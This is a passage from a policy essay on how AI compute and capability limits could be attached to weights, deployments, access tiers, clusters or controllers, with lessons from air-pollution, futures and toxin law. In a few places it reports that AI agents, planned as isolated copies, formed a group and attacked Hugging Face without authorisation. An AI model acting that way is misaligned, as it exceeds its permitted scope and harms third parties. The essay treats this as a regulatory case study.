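The same independence is a weakness, because developers add much of a model's usefulness after pre-training. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer replies that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pre-training scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the later model was far more capable. Pachocki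 concedes that reasoning step by step drastically increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. Companies also use different test data, so a score of 0.76 at one company may not be comparable to the same score at another.

A limit based on loss alone would therefore have missed some of the largest recent gains. A week after Pachocki's article, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* endorsed the measure only "alongside other evaluations", which seems right.

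A regulator that sets a threshold on weights must also decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Developers routinely fine-tune a model, compress it or train a smaller one on its answers. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safeguards for models derived in these ways from a model below its High capability threshold, unless it has reason to believe that their abilities have increased significantly. A regulator could adopt the same presumption, but it would need a way to detect such increases.

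The larger problem is that the danger depends only partly on the weights. A single copy in a sealed laboratory has the same weights as 21,250 copies with internet access, so a threshold that treats them alike will be too strict for the single copy or too lax for the 21,250.

### Attaching it to the deployment

A threshold can instead apply to a deployment, meaning a particular cluster running the model with particular software and safeguards. OpenAI already largely does this. Its framework covers any new or changed deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address, and adding significant features to an old model can require a new assessment.

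OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. At each stage, the company asks whether its combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. It trusts the model least during training, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring then. OpenAI now believes companies should train frontier models without live internet access, and its own protections include cutting an entire cluster off from the internet.

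The cluster is a natural unit here because an inspector can check whether its network connection is closed and its monitoring is running. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the same models were dangerous in one deployment and much less so in another. The evidence comes from OpenAI itself, but the conclusion is plausible.

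A rule for deployments fails if inspectors apply it to each one separately. Alpha could divide its copies into 3,750 at Site A, 10,000 at Site B and 7,500 at Site C, and each site could pass an inspection. If agents at the three sites could exchange messages, they would form a group of 21,250 copies. The July incident went wrong in this way, because OpenAI had planned for isolated agents but the agents formed a group. An inspector would have to test whether the sites are isolated. Deployments that the same party controls should probably count together unless that party can show that they cannot communicate.

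A threshold tied to deployment could also apply too late, because a model may become dangerous during training, before anyone has described a deployment to inspect. OpenAI avoids this by treating research as a stage with its own review, and a legal definition would have to do the same. Otherwise, a company could keep its most capable model for its own staff and never trigger the rule.

### Attaching it to the party with access

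Under the third approach, what a model may do depends on who is using it. Anthropic offers one model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, so a threshold on weights would apply to both or neither.

OpenAI likewise gives different users different levels of access to Astra's abilities. Ordinary users get a version that should refuse advanced requests about cyberattacks. A small group of testers were to receive the advanced abilities first, followed by defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk. Its published cyber scores for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue members' access, so an ordinary customer could not reproduce them.

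Restricting access this way keeps the benefits for people who need them. A company that maintains a web browser wants to know about its flaws before a criminal does, and a complete ban would deny the tool to the company as well as the criminal. The burden on everyone else seems tolerable, although according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards may stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

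The separation between users is imperfect. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards apply to the requests it doesn't refuse, but a determined user can keep trying. An approved user can also lend an account to someone else. If Alpha were refused access and Beta approved, Alpha could use its majority stake in Beta to get the answers through it, so an access rule needs the same affiliate clause as a capacity limit.

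Vetting users does not prevent harm that the model causes without a malicious user. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face with no customer involved, and any list of parties entitled to use OpenAI's models would include OpenAI. OpenAI accepts this point for Astra, and plans separately for misuse and for the model's own unauthorised actions, including during development.

An access tier should also limit how many copies a user can run at once. A security researcher running ten copies and one running 75,000 might both be honest, but a mistake by the second could do much more damage before anyone stopped it. A provider can easily enforce such a limit because it runs the copies itself.

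### When anyone can download the weights

None of the three approaches works well once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and run. Users can run the model without the safeguards on the developer's servers, and they can often remove trained refusals with further training. A rule for deployments would have to reach everyone who downloaded the model, most of whom could not carry out a serious safety test. Access tiers and the duty to protect the weights lose their purpose, because anyone can already get the weights.

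The weights are still the best place to attach a threshold for models whose weights will be published, as long as the duty applies before publication. OpenAI's framework treats a release of weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and its testers should fine-tune the model as an attacker might. A model that passed its assessment as a hosted service could then fail as a download. The test also has to allow for years of better software and cheaper chips, since the developer cannot recall the weights.

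One company's release can also weaken another's thresholds. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI reserves the right to reduce its own. It would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are reasonable for a business with competitors, but the provision makes OpenAI's threshold depend partly on the least careful developer.

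Once the weights are public, a government can still limit the hardware used to run them. A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents per party would allow at most 12,500 copies of a model that needs 8 of them per copy. The draft treaty's limit of 16 would allow two copies in an unmonitored cluster, and even a limit of 8 would allow one.

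## Combining the two tests, with lessons from other fields of law

A limit on hardware can use both the cluster and the controller. Picture a grid with a row for each party and a column for each cluster. The entry x(p, k) is the capacity that party p controls in cluster k. A cluster test adds up a column, and a controller test adds up a row:

Total for cluster k = Σ x(p, k), summed over all parties

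Total for party p = Σ x(p, k), summed over all clusters

A government can combine the two tests in three ways. It can require both, which means counting only the compute that one controller holds in one cluster. It can treat either as sufficient, so that the rule applies to any cluster or controller whose total exceeds the limit. Or it can attach a different duty to each test, such as registration and inspection for each large cluster and a cap on each controller's total.

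The table compares these combinations with the simpler tests, using the hypothetical government's limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Except in the title test, the controller is whoever has the right to choose the workloads.

| Test | Largest totals (H100-equivalents) | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Site A: 120,000 | The cloud provider, as Site A's operator |
| Title | The cloud provider: 200,000 | The cloud provider |
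| Controller, without Beta | Alpha: 110,000 | Alpha |
| Controller, with Beta | Alpha: 170,000 | Alpha |
| Controller, with Beta, exempting sites leased to one tenant | Alpha: 90,000 | Nobody |
| Both tests required | Alpha at Site B: 80,000 | Nobody |
| Either test sufficient | Site A: 120,000; Alpha: 110,000 or 170,000 | The cloud provider and Alpha |

A rule that applied only when both tests were met would cover nobody, because Alpha's largest holding at one site is 80,000 H100-equivalents and the other 39 tenants of Site A have only 90,000 between them. Alpha could lease ten more sites like Site B, control 910,000 H100-equivalents and still be under the limit. The American remote-access rule has a similar gap, since it counts what a customer can use in one data centre or one linked group.

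The argument for requiring both tests to be met is that this would exclude scattered chips that cannot easily work on one model, and landlords whose many tenants are unrelated. But how easily scattered chips can work together depends on the network. If the provider joined Sites A and B with a fast enough cable, they would form one cluster, and Alpha's 110,000 chips there would be over the limit.

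The wording also matters. A statute might cover "any party above the controller limit that uses a cluster above the cluster limit". Alpha meets both conditions because it has 110,000 chips in total and uses part of Site A. It could escape the statute by moving its 30,000 chips from Site A to a smaller site, which would leave its total unchanged.

Applying the rules when either test is met closes these gaps but makes the provider responsible for its tenants' combined size. If both tests triggered a cap, the provider would have to remove 20,000 H100-equivalents from Site A, and some tenants would lose capacity because of how much the others use. If each test instead triggered its own duty, the provider would have to register Site A and admit inspectors, while Alpha would have to give up 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 70,000 if Beta's were counted too. The two limits could also differ. A registration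 threshold of 50,000 would cover all three sites without lowering anyone's cap.

Lawmakers in other fields have had to decide what to add together too, and some of their rules have decades of disputes behind them.

### Air pollution: one plant under one controller

The US Clean Air Act programmes for large polluters require both tests and add a third. Officials treat several activities as one source if they are on contiguous or adjacent land, are under common control, and belong to the same industrial grouping. Their combined emissions determine whether the source needs a major polluter's permits. Because the harm is pollution of the surrounding air, the regulated unit is roughly a factory. A federal court held in 1979 that this unit should match the "common sense notion of a plant".

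The main guidance on control is the Meadowbrook letter of April 2018, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2018) answered a question from Pennsylvania. Meadowbrook Energy planned to build a plant next to a landfill and turn the landfill's gas into pipeline-quality natural gas. The two sites were contiguous and shared an industrial code, so the answer depended on control. Neither company owned any part of the other. But the landfill was legally required to control its gas and would normally rely on Meadowbrook to take it, and Meadowbrook would rely on the landfill for its first supply.

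EPA previously weighed many factors, such as shared staff, shared equipment and mutual dependence, and sometimes found common control because one company could influence how much the other produced. The letter abandoned that approach. Control now means the power to dictate another company's decisions, through ownership, contract or other means, so that the other company has no real choice. Those decisions must be ones that could affect whether air-pollution requirements apply to the other company or whether it complies with them, so guarding a neighbour's site doesn't count.

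Under this test, EPA considered the landfill and Meadowbrook separate sources. The landfill could burn all its gas in its own flares if Meadowbrook stopped taking it. Meadowbrook did not have to buy all the gas, and it was looking for other suppliers. EPA also thought it unfair to hold a company responsible for decisions it could not make. If the two had counted as one source, a landfill official might have had to certify that Meadowbrook's equipment complied with the law without having access to that equipment.

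The distinction between dictating and influencing would be useful in a compute rule. An official using EPA's old factors might have treated SpaceX's dependence on rent from Anthropic as control. Under the Meadowbrook test, that dependence is only influence, as long as SpaceX can still refuse what its customers ask. Alpha, by contrast, can normally dictate what Site C runs because it holds a majority stake in Beta, so all 60,000 H100-equivalents would count toward Alpha's total.

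A drafter would still have to say which decisions are relevant. If the limit is meant to restrain the scale of training, the relevant decision is what the chips run. If it is meant to protect model weights from theft, the decisions of the company that supplies the guards matter a great deal.

### How companies have contested common control

Companies have fought over these findings because two small sources may escape duties that one large source would have. In New Jersey, ownership of the Ocean County Landfill and its gas-to-energy plant changed while officials were reviewing them. EPA (2015) applied the older, broader test to the facts after the change and still found common control. The landfill company also went to court over an EPA letter on the matter. EPA argued in its brief that the court lacked jurisdiction and that the agency's reading of "common control" was consistent with the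 Act.

Mezzacappa and Sullivan (2015), writing for an engineering consultancy, advised landfill and energy companies to study a regulator's earlier decisions and plan accordingly "to avoid an unwanted common control determination". This advice is legitimate, and lawyers would give AI developers similar advice as soon as a capacity limit passed.

The Meadowbrook letter was meant to make results more predictable, but it does not bind the states, which issue most of the permits. EPA (2018) restated the test that October in a letter about a landfill-gas project in Wisconsin. According to a law-firm note, *EPA Limits Meadowbrook and Ameresco Scope* (tburggraff, 2021), a letter EPA sent to New Jersey the following July appeared to limit the reach of both earlier letters and give states more latitude. A compute rule that let each state decide what counts as control would probably drift in the same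 way, and a developer could choose where to sign its leases.

Companies sometimes want officials to combine their emission sources. The Meadowbrook letter warns that a group might over-aggregate to share credit for one member's emission cuts. A compute limit set as a percentage would give companies the same incentive. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, a larger worldwide total would have allowed a "universal" company to place more chips in any one country.

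These rules already affect AI companies, because many data centres now have their own power plants. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, updated in October 2026, still lists the Meadowbrook letter as guidance. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* explains that treating a data centre and its power plant as one source can push their combined emissions over the major-source threshold.

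A company may also be sued without any dispute over control. In April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over 27 gas turbines that power Colossus 2, alleging that the company installed them without the necessary permits. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) reported that the complaint seeks up to $124,400 for each day of violation. On 30 October, Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, announced that the court had refused to dismiss the case. If the allegation is right, the turbines were running before any official had decided what counted as part of the source.

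The adjacency condition is a poor fit for compute. Under EPA's 2019 guidance, "adjacent" means physical proximity alone, which makes sense for air pollution. But chips 1,000 km apart can train one model over a fast link, and a compute rule that copied the condition would treat them as separate sources.

Case-by-case findings suit a factory that will stand for decades, but a compute regulator also needs an answer that applies from the first day. Pennsylvania asked EPA for an opinion on 14 February 2018, received it 75 days later, and still had to make the final decision. In those 75 days, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation could complete two runs of 10^26 FLOP.

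Air permit officials usually consider how much a source could emit, and an operator can accept a legally binding condition that keeps that amount below the threshold. This option would transfer well to compute. Alpha might accept a condition to leave 10,000 of its 110,000 H100-equivalents switched off, which the provider could confirm from its records. That would bring Alpha down to the limit without breaking its leases.

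### Commodity positions: count first, exempt later

American commodity regulators start from the opposite presumption. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat, at a set price on a later date. Someone who holds enough contracts can move the price, so the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many a speculator may hold. The limit applies to the trader, not to each account, because contracts spread across ten accounts can move the price as much as the same contracts in one.

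The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) requires a person to combine the positions in every account whose trading they control or in which they own at least 10%. The rule counts all the contracts in such an account, not a proportional share. It treats people who act together under an express or implied agreement as one person. Anyone who holds or controls several accounts with substantially identical trading strategies must also combine those, even if an exemption would otherwise let them count the accounts separately.

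Under this rule Alpha's total would be 170,000 by default, because 60% is above 10%. Alpha could then ask for an exemption, which is open even to an owner with 100%. It would have to show that neither company knew the other's trading decisions, that they traded through separately developed systems, and that they shared no employees who controlled trading. They would also need written procedures to keep their trades secret from each other, including separate premises, and risk-management systems that did not pass information about one company's trades to the other's traders.

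Drafters could translate most of this into conditions about AI. Alpha and Beta might need separate staff to choose their workloads and be barred from accessing each other's weights, code or training plans. They already have separate sites. An inspector can check such conditions more easily than a shareholder's influence over a board.

Another exemption lets banks, insurers and fund operators leave client accounts out of their totals if an independent manager makes all the trading decisions without day-to-day direction. Those contracts count toward the manager's own total, which must stay within the limit. The exemption does not apply in the spot month, when a contract is close to settlement, if the seller has to deliver the physical goods. A compute rule could similarly count Beta separately from Alpha in ordinary times, but count them together whenever either started a very large training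 run.

The exemption for majority owners was controversial. In 2013 the CFTC proposed requiring them to apply for permission and wait for a decision. They would also have had to certify that the subsidiary's speculative positions did not exceed 20% of any limit. Industry groups called this unworkable, and the final rule let every owner of 10% or more claim the exemption by filing a notice, which took effect as soon as the CFTC received it. A senior officer had to certify that the conditions were met. Senator Carl Levin had warned that the CFTC would find it virtually impossible to check such notices in time. Public-interest groups argued that companies would get around the limits by creating subsidiaries.

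The CFTC replied that a parent and subsidiary that met the conditions would be no more able to act together than two unrelated traders. It said it had kept ownership as the default because a pure control test would have required it to assess control individually across the whole market, and owners could have used quiet influence to get around the limits. The strongest lesson for compute seems to be that ownership, which is easy to find, is a good reason to count two companies together until they show that they are independent.

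CFTC staff suspended the duty to file these notices on 6 February 2017, eight days before the rule took effect, according to the CFTC's own history of the relief. They have extended the relief repeatedly since. FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG (2025), three industry associations, asked for another extension in June 2025. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* reports that the resulting letter covers some of the duties to add positions together as well as the filings. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) explains that the letter has no fixed end date and will last until a future rule replaces it.

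Cost doesn't seem to fully explain the delay, since the CFTC had estimated that 240 entities would spend a total of about $1.1 million a year on the filings. A government that planned to rely on similar notices from AI developers should expect years of lobbying over them. It would at least need the power to demand evidence at any time, as the exchange operator CME can from traders who claim an exemption, according to its *Position Limits*.

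Mistakes are also easier to detect and undo with futures than with chips. Exchanges and brokers keep a record of every contract, whereas no central body knows where every chip is. A trader who exceeds a limit can usually sell the excess, but a developer that completes a training run keeps the model even if it later gives up the chips. An exemption that takes effect as soon as a company files for it is therefore too generous for compute. The CFTC's abandoned proposal, under which majority owners would have had to wait for approval, would be safer.

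### Toxins: a small amount for each scientist

American rules on dangerous germs and toxins show how to exempt small holders. A laboratory normally has to register before working with a "select agent" such as the Ebola virus or ricin. *HHS select agents and toxins*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, exempts a toxin if the total controlled by one principal investigator never exceeds a set limit, which is 1,000 mg for ricin and 1 mg for botulinum toxin. The same limits apply to treating physicians, vets, commercial manufacturers and distributors.

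Because the harm is poisoning, the quantity one person holds is a reasonable guide to the danger. The limit applies "at any time", so even a brief excess violates it, however low the average. The Code of Federal Regulations (2007) defines a principal investigator as the one individual whom an institution designates to direct a project, which makes it easy to identify the person responsible.

However, counting by person does not limit the total held in one building. If 20 investigators at one institute each hold the maximum exempt amount, the institute has 20 times that amount and may still not have to register. NIH's *Requirements for Possession, Use, and Transfer of Exempt Quantities* addresses this by adding inventory tracking and security rules at all NIH campuses. NIH can see the whole stock, so it evidently prefers not to rely on the federal exemption alone.

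The federal rule partly closes the gap by regulating transfers. A supplier must verify and document the recipient's identity and legitimate need for the toxin, and must report suspicious activity. Officials can inspect these documents without notice. The same approach would work for chips. A buyer of eight H100s might not have to register, but the seller would still record the buyer's name and address, so officials could see if 50 small buyers had the same address.

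A per-scientist limit would work badly for an AI developer. If Alpha divided its 110,000 H100-equivalents among 200 project leaders, each would have 550, but Alpha could combine the chips for one training run by changing its scheduling software. Unlike a fixed amount of toxin, which does not grow, the computation done by a fixed number of chips accumulates, so even a small group of chips can complete a large training run given enough time.

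The rule has no small-amount exemption for viruses and bacteria, presumably because they can multiply. The same distinction makes sense for AI. Chips resemble toxins because a few can do only a limited amount of work at once. Model weights are more like viruses, because anyone with one copy can make more. A government could therefore exempt small holdings of chips but not any copy of a dangerous model's weights, even one stored on a small computer.

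### Records for each combination

A cluster test needs a chip register and site inspections. The register would list each chip's serial number, location and owner, and sellers and operators would update it after every sale or move. Inspectors would check a sample of serial numbers against the machines in the building and find out which machines are networked together.

A controller test needs different records. Billing records from every provider show how much capacity each tenant has, and compute accounting can estimate how much work the tenant did. Corporate filings show who owns the tenant. Leases show who can choose the workloads and whether the landlord can take the capacity back.

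Requiring both tests would be the easiest combination to enforce. No party can control more hardware in a cluster than the cluster contains, so the regulator could ignore every cluster below the limit. In the example, it would need billing records and corporate filings only for the tenants of Site A. It would have to check whether any of those tenants shared an owner, but not what they rented elsewhere. This is less work, but the regulator would not examine the sites where Alpha has most of its hardware.

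If meeting either test were enough, the regulator would need the register and inspections as well as billing records from every sizeable provider, because small rentals can add up to a large total. An error in either set of records could also trigger the same penalty.

Separate duties need the same records but divide the work more sensibly. The provider knows what is in its building, so it would maintain the register entry for Site A and host inspections. Alpha knows its leases and subsidiaries, so it would file one statement of its worldwide total. The regulator could check that statement against the providers' bills, and a mistake in the register would not by itself put Alpha over its cap.

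### What an inspection leaves unknown

Most proposals for verifying international AI agreements focus on hardware. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor declared sites and would make governments responsible for what happens there. An inspector inside a building can count the chips, identify their type, see how they are connected, and make a reasonable guess about whether they are training a model. Finding chips that a developer has kept off the register requires other evidence, such as chip tracking and reports from whistleblowers.

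None of this establishes who controls the chips. At Site C, an inspector would find Beta's machines, Beta's staff and an accurate register entry in Beta's name. Alpha's power to appoint Beta's board comes from a shareholder agreement, which may be kept in another country. Even a cryptographic proof of what a chip had computed would not identify who ordered the work.

An agreement between governments can partly avoid this problem by making each country responsible for every cluster on its territory, but not if the agreement also caps what one company may control worldwide. Inspectors would then need access to leases and ownership records, which governments may be more reluctant to provide than access to server halls. A government that secretly controlled a company would also have a strong reason to supply false records. Verification by inspection is therefore much better developed for the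 cluster part of a combined rule than for the controller part.

### A clause against artificial splitting

Every combination of the two tests gives companies a reason to divide a cluster, a company or a lease. The draft treaty bans breaking up clusters to get below its limit, and the Meadowbrook letter warns against artificially separating a source for the same purpose. Both depend on motive, which is hard to prove when a company can cite cheaper land or a shortage of electricity as its reason.

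The CFTC's clause on people who act together is easier to use because it depends on an agreement, which need not be written. For compute, a regulator could count clusters together if they contributed to the same training run, and count companies together if they had agreed to pool hardware or to let one choose the other's workloads. If Alpha sold just enough of Beta to fall below a majority cut-off, but the buyer had promised to vote as Alpha asked, the clause would still add Beta's chips to Alpha's total.

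Such a clause would also spare unrelated companies whose servers share a building, although inspectors could still visit the building. The regulator would usually have to prove an unwritten agreement from emails, payments and employee testimony, so protecting whistleblowers matters as much here as it does for finding hidden chips.
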